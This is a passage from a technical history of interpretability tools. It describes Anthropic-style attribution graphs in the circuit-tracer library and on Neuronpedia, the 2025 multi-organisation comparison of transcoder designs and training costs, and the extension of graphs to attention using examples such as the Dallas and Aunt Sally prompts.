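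The user first loads a model and its transcoders as a single object, which the library calls a replacement model. The main difficulty is memory. By the earlier arithmetic for Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2.5 million features has about 84 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 170 gigabytes, while the model itself needs about 5. Most of the weights belong to the decoders, and most features are inactive on any one prompt, so the library leaves the decoders on disk and copies them to the graphics card only when needed. Hanna and colleagues say the loaded object then takes up about as much memory as the model alone.

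This lets the library handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model is the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for which the team later trained per-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. The library runs on only one card and does not yet support the graphics hardware in Apple's computers.

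The library builds the graph with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues. By default it explains the most likely next tokens, but the user can choose another target, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, to study why a model preferred one answer to another. The number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the table of edges between them grows with the square of that number, so the user can limit how many features to explain. According to the documentation for version 0.5.0, a build that a third party published from its own copy of the code, the default limit is 7,500 features, which the library processes in batches of 256.

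The library prunes graphs with Anthropic's procedure, and version 0.5.0 uses Anthropic's thresholds by default. The example in the workshop paper keeps slightly less of the edges' influence, 95% instead of 98%. The viewer, also Anthropic's, records in the page's URL which nodes the user has selected and grouped, so a script can read the groups from there and intervene on those features.

An intervention consists of four numbers: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new activation. In one example, Hanna and colleagues set feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3 of the Michael Jordan prompt. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of the transcoder features, so the user can see how the change affected other features as well as the output. The user can intervene on any text without first computing a graph.

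The library offers three kinds of intervention, which differ in how much of the model can respond. With iterative patching, the default, later MLP layers respond to the change and can pass on further effects. With constrained patching, the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers stay fixed, as in Anthropic's experiments. With direct-effects patching, everything between the feature and the output stays fixed, so the feature can affect the output only directly.

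The user also decides whether to freeze the attention patterns. Freezing them tests the graph under its own assumptions. If they are free, the heads may attend to different tokens after the change. This would also happen in the real model, but it can't be predicted from the graph. When the model generates several new tokens during an intervention, attention has to be free, because tokens that weren't in the original run have no recorded pattern.

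To use their own transcoders, people have to upload the weights with a short file listing where in the model each transcoder reads and writes. They also have to collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so that the viewer has something to show for it. By default, the library runs on TransformerLens, which supports most common families of open models. An alternative, NNSight, supports every language model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but it is slower and still experimental.

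### A session with Gemma 2 2B

The smallest setup is a free notebook on Google Colab, which provides remote computers with graphics cards. The notebook's T4 card has 15 gigabytes of memory, just enough for Gemma 2 2B. The usual first prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey and colleagues had used on Haiku. Completing it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

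1. **Load the model.** The user asks for the replacement model by giving two names, that of Gemma 2 2B and "gemma", the library's short name for the Gemma Scope transcoders.
2. **Compute the graph.** A single command takes the model and the prompt and returns the table of edges between tokens, features, error nodes and likely next tokens. The user can save it to a file and reload it later.
3. **Prune and display it.** Another command prunes the graph and writes the files for the viewer, and a third starts a small local server. The user then opens the graph in a browser.
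4. **Read and group the features.** Clicking a node shows the text that activates its feature. Holding the control key and clicking pins the node to the selection, and holding G while clicking on several nodes merges them into a supernode, which the user can then label.
5. **Intervene.** The user records the features' activations on the prompt, writes a list of new values for one supernode, and runs the model again with those values.

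The fourth step depends on judgement, and an annotated version of this graph on Neuronpedia shows what a finished one looks like. Hanna and colleagues' Gemma Scope graph covers 11 tokens, including a marker for the start of the text. Its authors reduced it to 26 nodes and put 19 of them into five supernodes:

| Supernode | Token where it is active | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
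| State | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities, or "say a capital city" | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The remaining seven nodes are three input tokens, the output "Austin" and three ungrouped features. The Texas group has six features on the same token, each in a different layer. CLTs should reduce this kind of repetition, but in a per-layer graph the user has to remove it by hand. The layer 20 feature is also active on the last token, where it has a second node.

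Computing such a graph takes much less time than reading it. Hanna and colleagues published no timings, but Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia's own computers produce a graph in a few seconds. The LessWrong post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* repeats an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

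### The two tests in the workshop paper

Hanna and colleagues tested the library by reproducing two of Anthropic's findings on Gemma 2 2B, starting with the Dallas prompt. They used a later CLT with 2.5 million features. They made one graph for this prompt and another for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for Texas in the first and for California in the second. They then tried to swap the states on the Dallas prompt by multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. That value presumably came from the Oakland prompt, since features that are inactive on the Dallas prompt would stay at zero when multiplied by ten. They constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21, late enough for all of the changed features to have an effect.

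| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not in the top five |
| Fort | 0.036 | not in the top five |

Their chart of these probabilities shows slightly different wording for the prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so repeating the test may give somewhat different numbers.

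The changes were large, and Hanna and colleagues describe no control in which they changed unrelated features by as much. Still, a general disturbance would be unlikely to make the capital of the inserted state the model's first choice. "San" may also fit, since it begins the names of several Californian cities. The result is good evidence that the model's answer depends on features for the state. It is weaker evidence about how much of the original answer came through Texas, because the experiment added California while suppressing Texas. Graphs of this model also show a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which could exist alongside the one through Texas.

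The other test used the Gemma Scope transcoders and the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku uses partly separate features for the concept of basketball and for the language of the answer, and the Gemma graph also had both kinds. Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start marker, and kept them there while the model continued the sentence. This changed Gemma's continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

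The model switched to English and stayed on the subject of basketball, as expected from the graph. But Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have disturbed more than the language. It is hard to tell because Hanna and colleagues print only one continuation of each kind.

Both tests check that the library can recover findings its authors already expected. They don't measure how often its graphs are right about a new prompt. Hanna and colleagues present the tests as short demonstrations and point out that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an explanation of a whole task.

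### What Neuronpedia adds

Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without a graphics card or any programming. A visitor types a prompt, presses a button and gets a graph that anyone can open from its web address. At launch, this worked only for Gemma 2 2B. By Lin's count, visitors generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. By early August, Lindsey and colleagues put the total at more than 7,000. If the two counts cover the same thing, users made fewer than half as many graphs in the next eight weeks as in the first two.

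The site also has an API, through which other programs can request graphs, and a Python package that generates a graph with a single line of code. These are useful to researchers who want graphs for hundreds of prompts. Neuronpedia limits how many requests each account can send but raises the limit free of charge for researchers who ask.

People who use other models or methods can upload their own graphs if the files follow a published format based on Anthropic's. The site offers the same viewing and grouping tools for these graphs. By June, Goodfire had uploaded a graph of GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI had uploaded one of a four-layer research model. EleutherAI made a separate open library for attribution graphs, Attribute, at about the same time as circuit-tracer.

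Neuronpedia also labels features automatically, which the local version of the library does not do. Lin found that the site's existing labelling method, in which a language model is shown the text that activates a feature, worked poorly for features that mainly promote a particular next token. Such features are common in the later layers of attribution graphs. He and his colleagues wrote a new method that also shows the language model the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. They ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma Scope transcoders.

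One feature they tried, number 5943 in layer 21, belongs to the "say a capital city" group in the Dallas graph. The old method had described it as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one labelled it "cities". For a feature in layer 20, the old method gave "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reader. The new one labelled it "say 8", because the next token was always an 8. Lin acknowledged that the new method could miss patterns that span longer stretches of text, because it mostly works from lists of single tokens, though he had not found a case of this. He gave examples but no overall accuracy score, so users still need to check the labels that matter to their argument.

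Until August 2025, Neuronpedia visitors had to use the library to test a graph by intervention. Neuronpedia then added interventions to the graph page, which Lin (2025) explains with the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. When he suppressed the "capital" supernode, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". When he suppressed the "Texas" supernode, it answered "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York. Adding a California feature that was not in the graph produced "Sacramento". Lin considered this strong evidence for the two-step explanation but not proof.

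The August update also added graphs for Qwen3 4B, a larger model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning often runs to hundreds of tokens, but Neuronpedia initially limited prompts for this model to 64, so visitors could study only the start of a long chain of reasoning.

Neuronpedia still hosts the GPT-2 small transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained in 2024, but visitors couldn't generate a graph from it when the graph page launched.

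## June to August 2025: five organisations compare transcoders

Users of the first release of circuit-tracer had only per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and nobody outside Anthropic had measured how much worse these were than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In the summer of 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared transcoder designs on open models and published the results together in August.

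Stepan Shabalin and Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI, Curt Tigges of Decode Research, Jack Merullo of Goodfire, and the Anthropic fellow Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the joint report's chapter on transcoder designs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also signed the report, but neither Lindsey nor Ameisen wrote this chapter. None of the five had been an author of the March paper whose main design choice they were testing, but they weren't working independently of Anthropic, which had spent a good deal of time helping the other groups implement its method. Lin writes that four teams divided up eleven types of transcoder, a heavy load for any one of them.

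### The separate implementations

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 small that its researchers trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all, and about 79 of them are active on an average token. The researchers used plain ReLU for simplicity and wrote their own code to build and prune the graphs, borrowing only Anthropic's viewer. They used the CLT to study the greater-than task.

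Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small reached a token accuracy of 59%, against 50% for Anthropic's largest CLT on 18L. Goodfire's researchers considered the two results consistent. The comparison is loose, because GPT-2 small has fewer layers in which errors can build up and Anthropic had removed easy tokens from its test. Still, a second group had made the method work from the published description, with a simpler activation function and about a seventeenth as many features.

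Besides Attribute, which can build graphs from CLTs, EleutherAI released clt-training, which trains CLTs and is meant for groups with few GPUs. It trains on activations as the language model produces them, without saving them to disk, and it can compute the gradients for one layer's transcoder before the model has reached the next layer. The drawback is that the tokens arrive in text order, since there is no store of activations to shuffle.

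Tigges wrote a third training library, which he documents on the *Cross-Layer Coding* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. It offers several activation functions and several ways of sharing decoder weights between layers, so it was well suited to comparing designs.

### The experiment on GPT-2

A CLT has many more weights per feature than a PLT, so a comparison at the same number of features favours the CLT. In the GPT-2 experiment, Lindsey and colleagues instead gave each design roughly the same number of weights. The totals here follow from the widths they chose and from GPT-2 small's 12 layers and its residual stream of 768 numbers:

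| Design | Features per layer | Encoder blocks | Decoder blocks | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 131,072 | 12 | 12 | about 2.4 billion |
| CLT | 32,768 | 12 | 78 | about 2.3 billion |
| Incremental CLT | 98,304 | 12 | 12 | about 1.8 billion |

The PLTs therefore had four times as many features as the CLT. An incremental CLT is a cheaper variant in which features share decoders.

The teams trained each design on 100 million tokens at several levels of sparsity. They then built unpruned graphs for 260 prompts and plotted the average replacement score against L0. GPT-2's residual stream vector is unusually long at the first token of any text. To keep this from distorting the scores, the teams put an end-of-text marker in front of every prompt and left the marker out of the attribution.

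CLTs generally beat PLTs, most clearly when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, the range that gives readable graphs. But the authors describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". A smaller set of experiments on Llama 3.2 1B gave the same ranking.

This confirms the March finding by Ameisen and colleagues that, with the same training compute, CLTs do better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others. It also goes further in one respect. The August comparison matched the number of weights, which keeps training compute roughly equal, at least for software that doesn't skip inactive features, and the CLTs still had higher replacement scores. The gap is smaller at equal compute than at equal numbers of features, which qualifies the impression left by Anthropic's paired example graphs, since those used equal numbers of features.

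The CLTs were trained on 100 million tokens, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest CLT for 18L, so the ranking might differ after longer training. The teams also judged designs only by replacement score, and a high score doesn't show that a graph is right. They did not compare how interpretable the features were, or whether interventions on the original model had the effects that the graphs predicted, both of which Anthropic had tried to measure.

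The difference nearly disappears in at least one other setting. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested both kinds in ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images, by replacing its MLP layers with them. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when the replacement was made only at the position that summarises the image. When it was made at every position, the two behaved alike, and both did badly if all the layers were replaced at once. The test measured the model's accuracy and did not compare graphs, so the results don't bear on the advantage in path length. The rest of the study used CLTs because only they show explicitly what each layer contributes to later ones.

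### Which activation function

Anthropic's recipe combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty. The August comparison tested it against ReLU with a tanh penalty and against TopK, which OpenAI researchers had applied to SAEs in 2024. TopK keeps the $K$ largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty because the user chooses L0 directly.

All three methods worked. JumpReLU was best for CLTs on GPT-2, while JumpReLU and TopK did about equally well for PLTs. On Llama, all three performed similarly. In March, Ameisen and colleagues had reported only a modest advantage for their recipe and suspected that other choices would do comparably well, which the August results support.

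For a small group, the amount of tuning may matter more than a small gain in performance. With JumpReLU, L0 depends on the penalty's weight, the constant inside the tanh function and the learning rate, and a bad combination leaves many features dead (never activating). Lindsey and colleagues warn that Anthropic's extra loss for keeping features alive can give a false impression of improvement, because it may keep features active that contribute nothing useful to the computation. TopK also produces dead features, but the remedies are simpler.

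A later comparison favours TopK more strongly. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B. Their JumpReLU version left 32.2% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features per token, and 41% of its features were dead. Their own version of TopK left 27.1% unexplained with 360 active, and 3% of its features were dead. However, their JumpReLU sparsity penalty differed from Anthropic's. It pulls L0, the number of active features per token, towards a target and weakens as L0 approaches it, and they blame this weakening for the high L0. The result is therefore evidence that JumpReLU is difficult to tune, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's recipe.

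Tigges recommends BatchTopK, which shares one budget of active features across a batch of tokens, so that a difficult token can use more than an easy one. When the CLT is in use, there is no batch to share a budget, so the user has to convert the rule into a fixed threshold for each feature. Zhuo and colleagues found that this conversion raised the unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%. Tigges's library also rescales the thresholds until each layer has the L0 it had in training, and he reports that the converted CLT often does better than it did at the end of training. Zhuo and colleagues followed the original conversion procedure, so the two reports need not conflict.

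### Skip transcoders

Cross-layer decoders are expensive, and the teams looked for cheaper ways to get the same benefit. One candidate already existed. Paulo, Shabalin and Nora Belrose, all of EleutherAI, had proposed the skip transcoder in January 2025 in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. It adds a matrix that maps an MLP layer's input straight to its output:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

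Without the middle term, this is an ordinary transcoder. If only 32 features are active, its output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 32 directions, whereas a real MLP layer responds along many more. The skip matrix, which has no sparsity penalty, can handle the linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the rest to the features.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output. To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from examples and then judge, from the description alone, whether the highlighted words in a new text were ones that activate the feature. They call this test fuzzing. They also measured how much the model's loss rose when the sparse network took the place of the MLP layer. With 32 active features per token, they found:

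| Model | Fuzzing score, SAE | Fuzzing score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M they also scored a transcoder with no skip matrix. It had a fuzzing score of 85.4%, nearly as high as the skip transcoder's, but its loss increase of 1.23% was slightly worse than the SAE's. So most of the gain in interpretability came from using a transcoder, and the gain in accuracy came from the skip matrix. This result is less favourable to plain transcoders than the 2024 paper's, where they matched or beat SAEs on loss. SAEs and skip transcoders were about equal on some other tests, such as how often a narrow feature takes over cases that a general one should cover.

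Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose concluded that researchers should move from SAEs on MLP outputs to skip transcoders. They ran no experiments on circuits but expected skip transcoders to do better there too, because of their lower reconstruction error.

Skip PLTs were also promising because a stack of them behaves somewhat like a CLT, with only one additional matrix per layer. If a feature in layer 3 adds a vector $d$ to the residual stream, the skip matrix in layer 4 reads the stream and writes $W_{\text{skip}}\,d$, just as if the feature had a second decoder vector for layer 4. The skip matrices are similar to the shared linear maps that Ameisen and colleagues had suggested in March.

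In the August tests on GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity. But their replacement scores were no better, and were usually worse except when very few features were active. On Llama, skip PLTs had some advantage over ordinary PLTs but did worse than CLTs.

The likely explanation is that the two measures treat the skip matrix differently. The matrix reads the whole residual stream, which includes the errors of earlier transcoders as well as the output of their features. Anything it gets right lowers the reconstruction error, but only what traces back through features to the input raises the replacement score. Suppose an MLP layer writes 10 along some direction. An ordinary transcoder's features supply 7, leaving an error of 3. A skip transcoder's features supply 4 and its skip matrix supplies 5, leaving an error of 1. If 2 of the skip matrix's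 5 came from errors in earlier layers, 3 of the 10 still trace back to errors. The reconstruction error has fallen by two thirds, but the share that the graph can explain is still 70%.

Lindsey and colleagues believe that errors carry forward, but they offer no experiment that isolates this effect. The evidence for the broader pattern is stronger. Within any one design, lower reconstruction error was closely associated with a higher replacement score, but designs with a skip matrix scored lower than others at the same error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide for tuning one type of transcoder but a poor way to choose between types.

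The result also makes it harder to say why cross-layer decoders help. One hypothesis is that an MLP layer is partly linear and a CLT's additional decoders mostly carry earlier features through that linear part. If so, skip matrices should do nearly as well, but they don't. The researchers left the question open.

### Incremental CLTs

Another way to save weights is to let features share decoders. Where an ordinary CLT has a separate set of decoder vectors for each pair of layers, an incremental CLT has just one set for each layer it writes to:

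$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Feature number 500 thus has an encoder in every layer, and its activity at layer 3 is the sum of what its encoders in layers 1, 2 and 3 have detected. The software keeps a running total from layer to layer, so this takes no more computation than PLTs with the same number of features. GPT-2 small needs 12 decoder blocks instead of 78. Memory use falls by a smaller proportion, because training can't discard one layer's activations before going on to the next.

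Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights, so this form of sharing lost the benefit of the cross-layer design. Adding a skip matrix made them perform as well as ordinary CLTs, although skip matrices had not helped PLTs on the same model. The teams were still investigating why.

They also tried sharing in the other direction, with each feature using one decoder vector for all the layers it writes to. This needed a learned scale and offset for each target layer to work well, and even then it did not beat the incremental version. The result fits Anthropic's observation, in its 2024 crosscoder note, that a feature's direction drifts substantially from layer to layer.

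By August 2025, there was mixed support for Anthropic's idea that a design that uses fewer computing resources could replace the full set of decoders. Simple sharing failed, the skip matrix alone failed on GPT-2, and combining the two looked promising on one small model.

### Training for the right final answer

Transcoders learn to copy each MLP layer, but a replacement model is meant to predict the same next token as the original, so the teams trained for that directly. They started with a trained set of skip PLTs for GPT-2, ran the model with all of its MLP layers replaced and no error terms, and compared its predictions with the original's. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They then continued training on the sum of this divergence and the usual reconstruction errors, scaled so that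 both had the same weight.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions moved much closer to GPT-2's, but the graphs' score fell slightly. The exercise was meant to raise that score, and the authors did not continue. They suggest that the reconstruction loss may have needed more weight, or that a different form of end-to-end training would work.

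Another possibility is that a later transcoder learns to cancel an earlier one's mistakes, since training on the final answer rewards any adjustment that improves it. That would improve the predictions without making the intermediate steps easier to trace. The experiment did not test this, and it covered only skip PLTs, which already had an unusual relation between error and score.

Draye and colleagues tried training CLTs directly on the replacement score in 2026, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they too went back to reconstruction error as a stand-in.

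### How sparse to train

A researcher who wants a small graph can train a very sparse transcoder, or train a less sparse one and prune its graphs more heavily. To find the best combination of sparsity and pruning, the teams pruned graphs from CLTs with different L0 values by different amounts, then compared replacement scores for graphs of the same final size. They counted a removed feature's contribution as error at that feature's layer and token.

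Graphs that relied entirely on sparse training or mostly on pruning scored worse than they could have. The researchers estimate that L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the finished graph. For a graph with about 10 features per token, that means training at an L0 of 50 to 100.

A plausible reason is that pruning removes features that don't matter for a particular prompt and output, while a sparsity constraint in training has to suit all kinds of text. The rule is a rough estimate from GPT-2, but it fits Anthropic's practice. Ameisen and colleagues were at the upper end of the recommended range, with an L0 of 88 for 18L and pruning that left about a tenth of the nodes.

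### Storage, memory and speed

Anthropic's cost estimates for outsiders counted arithmetic operations. The August work shows that other resources can run out first.

One difficulty is disk space, because training needs the input and output of every MLP layer on every token. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so at two bytes per number each token takes 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes. A billion tokens take more than 130 terabytes. Anyone who stores them in a commercial cloud also has to keep the GPUs there, because moving the data out is very expensive. Draye and colleagues later reduced the data for their Llama run from 20 terabytes to about 4 by keeping one byte per number and compressing the result. Rounding to one byte introduces an error of 12.5%.

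Most groups therefore keep a buffer of a million or so tokens, refill it as they use it up, and shuffle only within it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic shuffled all their training data by token and wrote that skipping this step "leads to significantly worse performance". But in August, Lindsey and colleagues found that training with no shuffling at all barely changed the final result, though it made training less stable. They suggest that large batches make shuffling less important. They give no figures for this comparison, and the models were much smaller than Haiku, so Anthropic's advice may still hold at larger scale. For small models, the finding makes EleutherAI's approach of storing nothing workable.

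Memory is the next limit, because the number of decoder blocks in a CLT grows with the square of the model's depth, from 78 for GPT-2 small's 12 layers to 666 for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. A CLT also has to train all its layers together, while PLTs can train a few at a time. The weights can be 16-bit numbers, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training became unstable unless these were 32-bit. Each weight therefore takes ten bytes of memory during training, eight of them for Adam's averages.

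By Anthropic's smaller estimate, a server with eight H100 cards could do the arithmetic for training the CLT for Gemma 2 2B in a little over a day. But at ten bytes each, the CLT's 67 billion weights need about 670 gigabytes, and the server has 640, so it could not hold the CLT in memory with the standard settings. The teams had some success with a version of Adam that keeps only one of the averages, which would reduce the total to about 400 gigabytes, but they were still evaluating it when they published. In some cases they could also store the averages as 8-bit numbers.

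When a CLT is spread over several GPUs, the connections between them can become the bottleneck. Anthropic split the features across GPUs, so each GPU computes a partial reconstruction of every layer, and the GPUs then have to exchange and add up these dense results. In March, Ameisen and colleagues described an alternative they had not built, in which each GPU holds a slice of the output instead and the GPUs exchange only the few active features. EleutherAI built a version of this. On four A40 GPUs, it used 47.8% of the theoretical computing power, compared with 40% when the features were split across the GPUs. This is a speed-up of about a fifth on a single machine with fast connections.

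Anthropic had also not built sparse kernels, the GPU routines that skip inactive features. EleutherAI timed several on a matrix with 128 active features per row. The fastest, from OpenAI and Meta, took 0.84 seconds for the forward pass. PyTorch took 0.87 seconds with one of its built-in sparse formats and 8.35 seconds with another. EleutherAI recommends the faster built-in format for most users because it handles a varying number of active features best. Google DeepMind wrote a version for JAX, Google's machine learning library, in which every chip selects the same number of features. This keeps the arrays the same size, but features on different chips no longer compete with one another, and the team was unsure how much harm this would do.

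Sparse kernels are also a practical reason to prefer TopK. The usual way of training JumpReLU thresholds gives some inactive features a gradient, so a sparse kernel, which skips those features, changes the training calculation slightly. Anthropic thought the difference might not matter but had not tested this.

Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of the largest possible saving in operations works out to a factor of 18 for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. When Zhuo and colleagues added sparse decoding to their TopK CLT for that model, each training step became 2.9 times as fast. A smaller speedup is to be expected, because the decoding routines spend nearly all their time fetching decoder vectors from GPU memory, and the encoder still has to check every feature on every token.

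## July 2025 to 2026: adding attention to the graphs

The transcoder designs in the August 2025 comparison differed only in how they replaced the MLP layers. All the resulting graphs still froze the attention patterns, so they didn't show why a head attended to a particular token. In March, Ameisen and colleagues had found that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

### What frozen attention hides

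Their simplest example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. It therefore shows that the answer comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model picked that word. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in small attention-only models through induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method might be a step backwards on this prompt.

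In the other example, a user asks when the Second World War ended and offers three answers: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this to the letter B and to a feature that fires on the text after "(B)". It leaves out the step where the model recognises 1945 as correct. The team found by hand three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that they mattered. Ameisen and colleagues guessed that the last token attends to the option where these features are active, but they couldn't test this with their graphs.

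### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Anthropic published its answer on 31 July 2025, when Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to the QK half of attention. An attention head turns the residual stream vector $x_q$ at the attending token into a query, and the vector $x_k$ at each token it might attend to into a key. The score is their dot product:

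$$s = (W_Q\,x_q)\cdot(W_K\,x_k) = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

An SAE on the residual stream writes each vector as a sum of decoder vectors $d$ weighted by activations $a$, plus a bias and an error. Substituting both sums gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)}\,a_j^{(k)}\,\big(d_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term pairs one feature at the query token with one at the key token. The number in brackets depends only on the weights, much like the fixed dot product in the 2024 factorisation. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which complicate this by making the query and key matrices depend on the token's position.

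A variant of the Sally prompt, with an Aunt Mary Sue, shows how such a table looks. At the second "Mary", Haiku attends to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate reasons for this. "Mary" features at the query matched features for the token after "Mary" at the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. With invented numbers, where the activations are in the headings and the third factor is the fixed weight, the contributions might be:

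| | Key: token after "Mary" (3) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

The score is 5.5, and almost all of it comes from the two matching pairs. The mixed pairs also contributed little in the real model, so a single query direction and a single key direction could not reproduce the table.

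With 100 active features on each side, a two-by-two table grows to 10,000 entries for each head and pair of tokens. A 30-token prompt has 465 such pairs, counting each token with itself, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes about 670 million terms. Ameisen and colleagues had named this quadratic growth as the drawback of the approach. Kamath and colleagues cope with it by sorting the terms by size and looking only at heads that carry an edge the researcher cares about.

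A high score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because the softmax function sets each token's share relative to the scores of all the others. If the next-highest token scores 2.5, "Sue" gets $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as much attention as that token. If another token scores 8, "Sue" gets only about a twelfth as much. A full explanation therefore has to cover the tokens that received little attention. The method also computes their scores, but a person still has to search them for the important inhibitory effects.

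### Finding the heads behind an edge

An edge in the March graphs adds up the contributions of every route from one feature to another. In GPT-2 small, information can cross a layer through any of 12 heads or straight along the residual stream, so there are 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes across five layers, before counting the different tokens they might pass through. Cross-layer transcoders don't reduce this number.

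Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by putting features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. They tried three approaches: a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, SAEs on the output of each attention layer, and SAEs on the residual stream at each layer. They chose the residual-stream SAEs because errors in the other two approaches accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

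For two features in adjacent layers, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, the part of the edge that runs through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\,A_h$$

Here $O_hV_h$ is the OV matrix of head $h$, and $A_h$ is its attention from the target's token to the source's. Each term is the head's loading on the edge. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1. A head with a weight of 0.4 and attention of 0.5 has a loading of 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.1 and attention of 0.9 has a loading of 0.27. The researcher picks the heads with the largest loadings and opens their tables of query and key features.

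These graphs have a serious drawback because they contain no transcoders. Edges that run through an MLP layer are gradients again and, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt at hand. Dunefsky and colleagues had built transcoders to solve this problem.

### What the method found in Haiku

On the Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges to "say Sally". Their attention scores combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second search relied on other heads that had acted earlier, at the first "Sally". There, first-name features matched features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the previous token, and the heads copied over the information that this was an aunt's name. This is roughly the induction mechanism, except that Haiku matches categories as well as exact tokens.

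To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. Haiku stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change 3–10% of the model's heads for this to happen. They suspect that when some heads stop attending, later ones attend in their place. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

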